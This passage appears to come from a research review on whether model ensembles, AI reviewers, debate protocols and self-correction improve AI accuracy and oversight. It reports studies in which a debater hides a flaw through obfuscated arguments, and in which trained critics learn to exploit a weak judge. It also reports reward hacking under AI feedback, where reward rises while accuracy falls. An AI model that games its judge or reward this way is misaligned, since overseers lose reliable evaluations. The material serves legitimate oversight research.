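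In one of their experiments, strong models trained on weaker models' answers gained more on tasks where the two had differed more. This is evidence that a model can learn from another's complementary knowledge, at least in training.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that mixing models reduced shared error a little. On its main set of questions, the errors of two estimates correlated at 0.91 when they came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for the effective number of voters, thirty estimates are worth 1.10 independent ones at the higher correlation and 1.65 at the lower. When teams of five debated, the spread of their estimates fell by 61% to 93% across four sets of questions.

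Larger models also make strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation may come from the events themselves, since a surprising result makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, and its questions may have been more or less predictable.

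Giving copies of one model different roles is an easier way to seek variety. *More Debate, Same Evidence* found that this worked only for some roles. The errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" had correlations from 0.67 to 0.93 on six datasets. A "sceptic's" errors were more distinct on some of the harder datasets, where their correlation with the advocate's fell as low as 0.29. But a sceptic that rejects more claims will make different errors even if it adds no new information.

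Debate also reduces the variety the agents start with. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of private reflection. Even a perfect debate would push this number towards one, because all the agents would adopt the right answer whenever any of them had it. More worryingly, debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer.

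### Different models as reviewers

If two reviewers find different flaws in a document, the writer can use both lists without having to choose between them, as one must with conflicting answers in a debate. However, combining the lists also combines their false alarms.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song Tae-Eun (2026) tested this view on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from it being a different model. A weaker outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

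The overlap between reviews gives some support to the idea that different models have different blind spots. Of the errors found by either of two Claude sessions, 52% were found by both, compared with 41% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session. Lu and colleagues also found that training models to reason reduced the gains from checking their own answers but increased the gains from checking answers from other model families. Stronger models may therefore benefit more from an outside checker, even if their errors are becoming more alike.

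*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a much larger study of scientific peer review, which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues reported in December 2026. Eight models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Each model came from a different family, so the panel was about as varied as the available models allowed.

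Even with all their reviews combined, the eight models on the panel missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had pointed out. The panel's ratings agreed with those of independent human reviewers about as well as the ratings of a panel of 2.4 to 3 people would.

Some of the missed weaknesses may not be blind spots. Wei and colleagues gave no credit in this measure for problems that only the models raised, and human reviewers of the same paper often disagree about its problems. Human reviews are also an imperfect standard. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct.

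Wei and colleagues then let the models read one another's reviews. The models' ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Estornell and Liu's framework predicts this for models that share a misconception, though it could also happen if the models were right and the human reviewers wrong.

In a separate test, nine models acted as editors and decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine voted to accept a paper that the conference had rejected, but most voted to reject it after reading the human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences had used them to make their decisions. Models that read those reviews would tend to reach the same decisions even if the AI reviews were equally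 good.

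## The view that a contest favours true claims

In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, one debater can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to look for errors in what the other wrote. None of the eight reviewing models stood to gain by exposing another's mistake. Irving and colleagues planned to train a model by having it debate itself, and they expected the contest to favour true claims even though both debaters would know the same things.

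Irving and colleagues reason that a lie has to fit all the surrounding facts, so one fact that doesn't fit is enough to refute it. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge can't. The honest debater says that a small rectangle in the picture contains the cat's green eye. The opponent claims that the animal is a dog and the green patch is a blade of grass. The honest debater can answer that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie gives the honest debater more to attack, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals to the judge. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but left formal tests to later work.

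"AI Safety via Debate" describes the hoped-for behaviour of trained models as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The paper predicts that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium.

### Narrowing a dispute

Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, and one debater, the claimant, says the total is 50,007. The judge could check this with 1,023 additions, but instead asks the claimant for the sum of each half of the list. The claimant gives 24,900 for the first 512 numbers and 25,107 for the rest. These add up to 50,007, so the judge has no objection yet. But if the total is wrong, at least one of these sums must be wrong too. The opponent, who has added up both halves, says the error is in the second. The claimant must then split that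 half in two and give a sum for each part.

Every round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds only one number remains. The claimant might then have to say that the 731st number is 56. The judge looks at the list, finds 49, and rules against the claimant. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. A list of a million numbers would take only twenty rounds.

The claimant can divide the error between the two halves in any way, such as overstating one by 100 and understating the other by 93, but at least one half will be wrong. If the claimant gives the true total, every later sum will also be true and the last number will match the list. Under these rules, an honest debater can win whether it makes the claim or challenges it.

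But the opponent has to identify which half is wrong. If it picked halves at random, and the claimant always kept the whole error in one half, the opponent would trace the error to a single number in only one debate out of 1,024. The judge would do just as well by checking one number at random.

Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below a very large limit, and the judge's last step is to test whether a single number is prime. They also compare debate to Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence about the whole tree because each player tries to exploit the other's weakest point.

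### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human judge with an arbitrary algorithm, $H$, that runs in polynomial time. Such a judge can answer questions in P without help. If a single debater offers a solution, the judge can check it, which covers NP. With two debaters taking turns, the question becomes whether

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

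In words, the first debater can open with a statement $x_0$ about the question $q$ so that, whatever the reply $x_1$, it can make a further statement $x_2$, and so on, and at the end the judge rules in its favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in a game with a limited number of moves, and simulating a system for exponentially many steps if a description of its state stays short.

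The theorem requires perfect debaters and a judge that applies its rule correctly at the last step. Perfect debaters might have to explore more lines of argument than any real computer could. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" reports one small experiment with nearly perfect play. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels, which neither could misreport, and each used a search program that could consult the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of images if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but on only 74.4% if any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. Making the liar commit to one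 digit therefore made lying much harder. The comparison with random pixels is weaker evidence that the contest itself helped, because the honest player also chose pixels that helped the judge and might have done even better without an opponent.

Human judges may not meet the theorem's conditions. Irving and colleagues worried that people might just keep their prior beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. This is progress against prior belief, but guessing between the two statements would have scored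 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the dispute over the sum, the opponent could find the faulty half by adding up the numbers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a false claim whose faulty part is much harder to find. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number, which is the product of two large primes, is itself prime. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, and therefore that at least one range contains a factor. But to say which one, the opponent would have to find a factor, and no known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer.

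A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent can't locate the flaw in the argument, even though both know it exists. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in their experiments. The judge can't solve it by rejecting every long argument, because many sound arguments are long. Nor can the judge rely on the opponent's failure to name a flaw, since the opponent would also fail if there were none.

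The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. An opponent of that kind could simply factor the number.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops this assumption for the honest debater. The claimant must write out a complete argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The opponent then names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can repeat each step and look for the first mismatch, so it no longer has to search for a hidden flaw. The false claim about the prime fails under these rules because the claimant would have to write out an impossibly long list of candidate factors.

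If the full argument takes $T$ steps, an honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The protocol sometimes has separate copies of a debater answer questions without communicating, which makes it harder for a dishonest debater to adjust its story.

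People don't always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people. The model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

This version requires the final answer to be fairly insensitive to small errors. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most $K\varepsilon$. The judge then needs on the order of $K^2$ human judgements, however long the argument is. With $K = 1$, the protocol as printed still requires about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and the theorem is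 mainly about how the number grows.

The larger drawback is that the claimant has to write everything out. A model that submits a program would have to document how and why every part of it works, whereas halving a dispute lets debaters skip everything they agree on. The theorem also doesn't cover conclusions that have no complete argument of manageable length. And it assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are right on average, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems.

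### Putting probabilities on subclaims

The 2025 protocol restores the shortcut by changing what each debater has to prove. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until human judgement settles the last one. The prover gets a larger reward for exposing a larger error, but only if it gets the direction right.

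Suppose the dishonest prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains the smallest factor. The estimator can't tell which one, so it gives each range a 10% chance and adds that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, which makes the overall claim false. The prover must find a mistake in these probabilities, but it doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average it gains almost nothing. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

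But the estimator can respond to a sound argument in the same way. If a proof needs all ten of its steps to hold, the estimator can assume that one unknown step is wrong, which makes each step 90% likely to be correct but the conclusion certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. For the ten-step proof, $\rho$ is 10.

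Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, to remove the majority. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study can therefore be enough to guarantee that the conclusion is overturned, but a smaller chance can't, so $\rho$ is 4.

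With $d$ levels of splitting, an honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim earns an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if its argument is stable, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computation can hold the average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where the estimator can make $\eta$ smaller by computing more. Right answers therefore pay better, provided that $\eta$ is well below $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With three levels, that threshold is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10. The estimator's work grows with $1/\eta^2$ and also with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. Ten subclaims already add a factor of about a billion.

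A July 2026 revision of the paper changed the definition of stability and corrected an error in the main theorem. The protocol still rejects some true claims, because a prover with only unstable arguments will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety. They argue that people should in any case distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements.

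### How much the judge has to read

The judge in the dispute over the sum followed all ten rounds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate a judge could read and still reach the right verdict. They let one debater write down the result of every step in a computation, while the other points to an alleged error. For a computation made up of $m$ elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most

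$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. The logarithm is the length of the pointer, and the remaining three bits are the disputed result and its two inputs. For about a million operations, this comes to 23 bits.

They prove that this efficiency is general. If a polynomial-time judge can settle a question through debate, some debate protocol lets the judge do so by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the question, because the judge needs about that many bits to choose where to look.

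These debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't bear on obfuscated arguments. Reading 23 bits is also much easier than understanding them. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in which the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean. The debate then has to continue until the debaters disagree about an inference simple enough for the judge to check.

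### A contest that tells the judge nothing

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen and colleagues reach a much less hopeful conclusion about competition. They treat debate as cheap talk, a type of game in which sending a message does not itself lower a player's payoff. One debater wants the judge to say yes and the other wants a no, whichever answer is right.

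An ideal judge updates its odds according to how much more likely a message is when the answer is yes than when it is no. If the judge starts at 60% for yes, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A message that the debaters would send three times as often when the answer is yes raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. But the debaters' rewards depend only on the verdict. If a certain message is the best way to win a yes verdict, the debater arguing for yes has just as much reason to send it when the answer is no. The message is then equally likely in both cases, and the judge stays at 60%.

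In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, the judge has no reason to listen because the debaters' messages carry no information, and the debaters have no reason to change them because the judge isn't listening. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst equilibrium, an ideal judge's probability of error after a competitive debate is $R(X_0)$, the same as if it used only what it knew before the debate, $X_0$. Opposed incentives alone therefore don't guarantee any gain in accuracy.

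They point out that this is compatible with experiments in which debate helped, such as those of Khan and colleagues. The theorem implies that an uninformative equilibrium exists, but the same game can also have informative ones. Real debates may also break the theorem's assumptions. Khan and colleagues' debaters, for instance, couldn't pass off an invented quotation as a verified one, so the evidence they could offer depended partly on what was true.

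In the dispute over the sum, an ideal judge who has the list already knows the total, so $R(X_0)$ is zero and the debate adds nothing. A real judge with little time still benefits, because the debaters show where to look. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes a judge with limited computation who can check the last step. Chen and colleagues' theorem includes neither the limit nor the check. The two results therefore don't conflict, and together they suggest that competition helps when it leads to something the judge can verify.

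In the tests where competitive debate scored below the stronger single model, Chen and colleagues found that debaters often made up evidence and sounded overconfident. The judge must have believed some of what they said. Babbling can't explain a loss of accuracy, since an ideal judge would ignore worthless messages and do no worse than before.

They also prove that if debaters in a consensus debate drop their disagreements to reach agreement, the shortened transcript can't give an ideal judge a lower probability of error than the full one. The judge does worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have changed its verdict. The reasoning is the same as for the data-processing inequality, because anyone who has the full transcript could shorten it. A real judge might still prefer the shorter version if the full one is confusing. In their experiments, though, consensus debates settled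 disputed cases largely without regard to which side was right.

From these results, Chen and colleagues rank collaborative debate first, consensus debate second and competitive debate last. But their definitions use the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best equilibrium for the other two. The best competitive equilibrium would also leave an ideal judge at least as accurate as before, so the ranking doesn't show which procedure works best in practice.

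### Training debaters

Neither theory predicts which equilibrium a model will reach in training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against itself about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and judges became more accurate. Irving and colleagues would expect this, but the experimenters assigned the answer each side defended, so the result concerns the judges' verdicts, not the accuracy of the model's own answers.

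Two later experiments did test a model's own answers. They trained the model to solve mathematics problems while a critic criticised its solutions to a weaker judge. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest that the choice of task partly caused this. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

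Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and compared debate with ordinary AI feedback, in which a judge model scores each answer and training rewards high scores. Such feedback risks reward hacking, where a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task better. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In debate training, the trained model played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Neither the judge nor the training used the answer key, so the researchers could use it to measure what the model had really learned.

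Under ordinary feedback, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. Under debate, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with ordinary feedback and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary feedback and the answer key, but that is only about two percentage points. Debate's lasting accuracy matters more than its higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

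Slower learning may explain part of the difference, because debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, a critique helped, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from the solver helped more. The rebuttal brought the solver's accuracy close to what it reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

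The critic's behaviour gives much less support to the idea that contests favour truth. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward rose only when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it almost always objected, as it did when told to argue against the solution. This differs from Irving and colleagues' game, where both debaters can choose the same answer. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues kept the contest balanced by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think a model trained by debate will learn to exploit its judge unless the rules restrain it.

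In a further test, they used the answer key to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it, but the critic made slow progress. When they instead trained it to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately, so being right was evidently not enough to persuade this judge. The judge ruled on the final answer and not on the reasoning, which may have made persuasion harder. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, so after the critic finds an error, the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

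It is also unclear how much the competition contributes beyond having a critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, but giving the solver as many extra tokens for reasoning did not. If the contest drives the gains, critiques selected to defeat the solver should help more than ordinary ones, but the results for the two did not differ significantly. The main test had only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small effect.

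In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results no better than ordinary feedback. Training may explain the discrepancy, because a solver trained against the same critic on thousands of problems can learn habits that get past it. Arcadia Alignment's method selects answers to one problem at a time, so it can't produce habits that carry over between problems.

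## The view that dialogue brings out abilities a monologue leaves unused

A critic might help even if it doesn't compete with the solver and has no information the solver lacks. A model may be able to find a mistake but not check for one while it is writing, and an objection or a message from a copy of itself could prompt it to check. On this view, critique can improve answers even if the model is no better at judging them than at producing them.

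The idea has a precedent in psychology. Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed in *Why do humans reason?* that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people rather than to improve a lone thinker's beliefs.

### Why people may reason better in company

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion, as opposed to the quick, unconscious inferences that make up most of thought. Listeners benefit from what others tell them but can also be misled, so they are wary. A speaker can overcome this distrust by giving reasons that the listener can assess. In an example from Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Sarah may ignore Martin's advice to take a different subway line, but she will probably follow it if he adds that her usual line wasn't working that morning.

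If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should treat their own arguments differently from other people's. They should look for reasons that support their own side and put little effort into perfecting them, because it is easier to wait for objections and answer only those. They should judge other people's arguments strictly, especially ones they disagree with, but still be willing to accept good ones.

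Mercier and Sperber's most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number. The right choice is the cards showing a vowel and an odd number. About 10% of people get this right alone, but groups have reached 80%.

Voting can't explain this result, since most groups would start with a majority for a wrong answer. If groups always followed a member who had already solved the problem, only about 41% of groups of five would get it right. Either the people in these groups were unusually good at the task, or some groups found an answer that none of their members had at first. Mercier and Sperber report that the latter often happens in experiments on group reasoning. They also cite transcripts in which most people changed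 their minds only after others convinced them that their first answer was wrong.

Under this theory, discussion doesn't always help. When the members of a group already agree, they add reasons for their shared opinion without examining them, and the group may become more extreme. The same would apply to copies of a model that all start with the same wrong answer.

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that the theory doesn't explain how the arguer benefits. A bias towards one's own side helps speakers spread beliefs they already hold, but doing so may not be in their interest. Someone who tells others where to find good food may end up with less of it. Speakers would benefit from being able to make others believe whatever suited them, but this bias doesn't give them that ability. Dogramaci concludes that the theory is incomplete as an account of why reasoning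 evolved. The objection doesn't settle whether people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own, which is the part of the theory that matters for language models.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by having people judge their own arguments without knowing it. In the first of two experiments, 237 people answered five logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their answer and an argument for a different answer, supposedly from another participant. For one problem, the reminder misstated their answer, and the argument attributed to another participant was their own.

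Among people who didn't notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% did in the second. In the first experiment, they rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, so they weren't simply being contrary. The share who gave the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

However, 53% of participants in the first experiment said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. These participants tended to have solved the problem correctly, and Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of those who missed the switch may not have been paying attention. The false reminder was also a hint, since it showed the right answer to anyone who had been wrong.

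People may also defend any answer they believe is theirs. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes a similar experiment on life expectancy, in which participants gave more weight to an arbitrary opinion they were led to believe was their own than to the opinion they had actually given earlier. This could explain why people in Trouche and colleagues' experiment rejected their own arguments, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

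Distrust doesn't seem to be what makes people strict when they judge others' arguments. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that people evaluated equally strong arguments similarly whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted.

### Conversation inside one model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. They develop this habit through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these chains work partly because they resemble a conversation among people. A single model asks questions, raises objections and changes its point of view.

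The study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with related models trained to follow instructions but not to reason. The models worked through 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each chain of reasoning: asking and answering a question, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

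The analysis compared models on the same problems and adjusted for chain length. The share of chains with repeated questions and answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The share with repeated changes of perspective was 21.3 points higher. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were larger, at 45.9 and 37.8 points. DeepSeek-R1 also used these behaviours more on harder problems.

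A language model used as an annotator can show that certain kinds of wording are more common in one set of texts than another. Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, with correlations from 0.63 for questions to 0.86 for conflicts. Given transcripts of human debates without names, Gemini also matched 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

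But those debates had several actual speakers, whereas a model's chain of thought has no list of speakers against which to check the annotator. Kim and colleagues' definition of conflict also includes phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right", which someone working alone might write. The counts therefore can't distinguish several perspectives from a single one that corrects itself. They also can't show that conversational behaviour improves the answers.

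To test cause and effect, Kim and colleagues altered the internal state of a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. As a model processes each token, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild such a list by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, or features, correspond to something recognisable, such as financial terms or expressions of frustration. Steering adds one feature to the activations while the model writes. If $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $d$ is the feature and $s$ is the strength of the steering, the new activations are

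$$h'_t = h_t + s\,d.$$

One experiment steered a model with a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", usually in conversation. The model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 problems, steering with a strength of 10 raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the feature with a strength of −10 lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model seems to have made little use of the feature by default.

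As a control, they tried 300 randomly chosen features linked to conversation and 300 others. The conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than the others did. This supports the idea that conversation helps, but the effect is small compared with the 27.7-point gain from the surprise feature, most of which probably came from something more specific than conversation.

The feature may have raised accuracy by making the model check its work. Steering added nearly six checks against the target number to the average chain, along with more backtracking. Checking is especially useful in Countdown, where a player can easily see that an attempt has failed and try another combination. An expression of surprise could prompt a check without a second point of view. The two accuracy figures also aren't adjusted for length, so some of the gain may have come from the model writing more.

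Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on Countdown, rewarding only right answers and correct formatting. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps. Questions and conflicts became more common although nothing rewarded them directly, possibly as a by-product of learning to search for solutions. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined.

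A further experiment compared dialogue with monologue more directly. Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model learned from 500 dialogues in which two to four characters solved a Countdown problem together, and another learned from monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version was right about 38% of the time and the monologue version about 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the dialogue version scored 40% at step 150 and the monologue version 18%. A Qwen model that had seen neither set of examples eventually caught up with the one that had learned from dialogues, so for Qwen the dialogues seem to have sped up learning without raising the final score.

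Both sets of examples contained right answers, so exposure to right answers can't explain these differences. But the sample dialogue in Kim and colleagues' paper includes a failed attempt followed by "Wait, let me recalculate", while the sample monologue goes straight to the solution. If these samples are typical, the models trained on dialogues also learned to notice a failure and start again. Monologues with the same false starts would be a better control.

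### The same error in the user's text and in the model's own

There is separate evidence that examples of correction matter. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error in two parts of a conversation. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter inserts "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply. A model that corrects the error only in the first version has the knowledge to correct it but doesn't use that knowledge in the second.

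Tsui measures the difference by comparing how often the model reaches the right answer in each version:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text and 28% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on problems ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. The models therefore recovered from errors in their own text about a third as often as from the same errors in the user's, but this doesn't mean they missed 64.5% of their own errors.

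Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave it at about 7%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% that DeepSeek-R1 reached without the added word. "Wait" gives no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors.

However, the word "Wait" does suggest that there is an error, and every case in this benchmark contains one. The test therefore measures a kind of repair rate but not the keep rate, since it can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. This means it doesn't settle whether self-correction raises accuracy overall.

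The two versions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in who seems to have made it. The model has to reply to a user's message, but after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, its reply is already complete and it can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of authorship and position. Part of the blind spot may just be a tendency to stop after giving an answer, which "Wait" interrupts.

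Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. In several common instruction-following datasets, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of reasoning models' output, the typical response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correction. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which suggests they would gain less from an outside prompt to reconsider.

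Tsui also used steering to make Llama and Qwen models process their own errors more like a user's. This led to more corrections, while steering in a random direction generally had little effect. "Wait" barely changed the activations along Tsui's steering direction, so it seems to work in another way.

These results suggest that debate among copies could help without adding information, because each copy in a consensus debate reads the others' errors as someone else's text. But the errors in Tsui's main test mostly came from other sources, and models may find those easier to recognise than their own. When Tsui moved errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected into the user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest.

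### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the blind spot mathematically. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues to write. Let $J_t$ be the matrix that describes how a small change in the activations at one token affects those at the next. Over $T$ tokens, these effects combine into

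$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t.$$

The spectral radius of this matrix, $\rho$, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If $\rho$ is 1.3, each application of the matrix enlarges a disturbance in the most sensitive direction by 30%. If $\rho$ is below 1, repeated applications shrink any disturbance toward zero. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho$ is at least 1. The error then persists and makes a wrong continuation seem at least as plausible as the right one.

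They report values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two instruction-following models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. This fits the claim, but any other quantity that reasoning training changes would also differ between the two pairs of models.

The proof also doesn't match Tsui's experiment. It treats an error in the user's message as text, but an error in the model's own answer as a disturbance in the model's activations. In the experiment, both errors are text the experimenter inserted.

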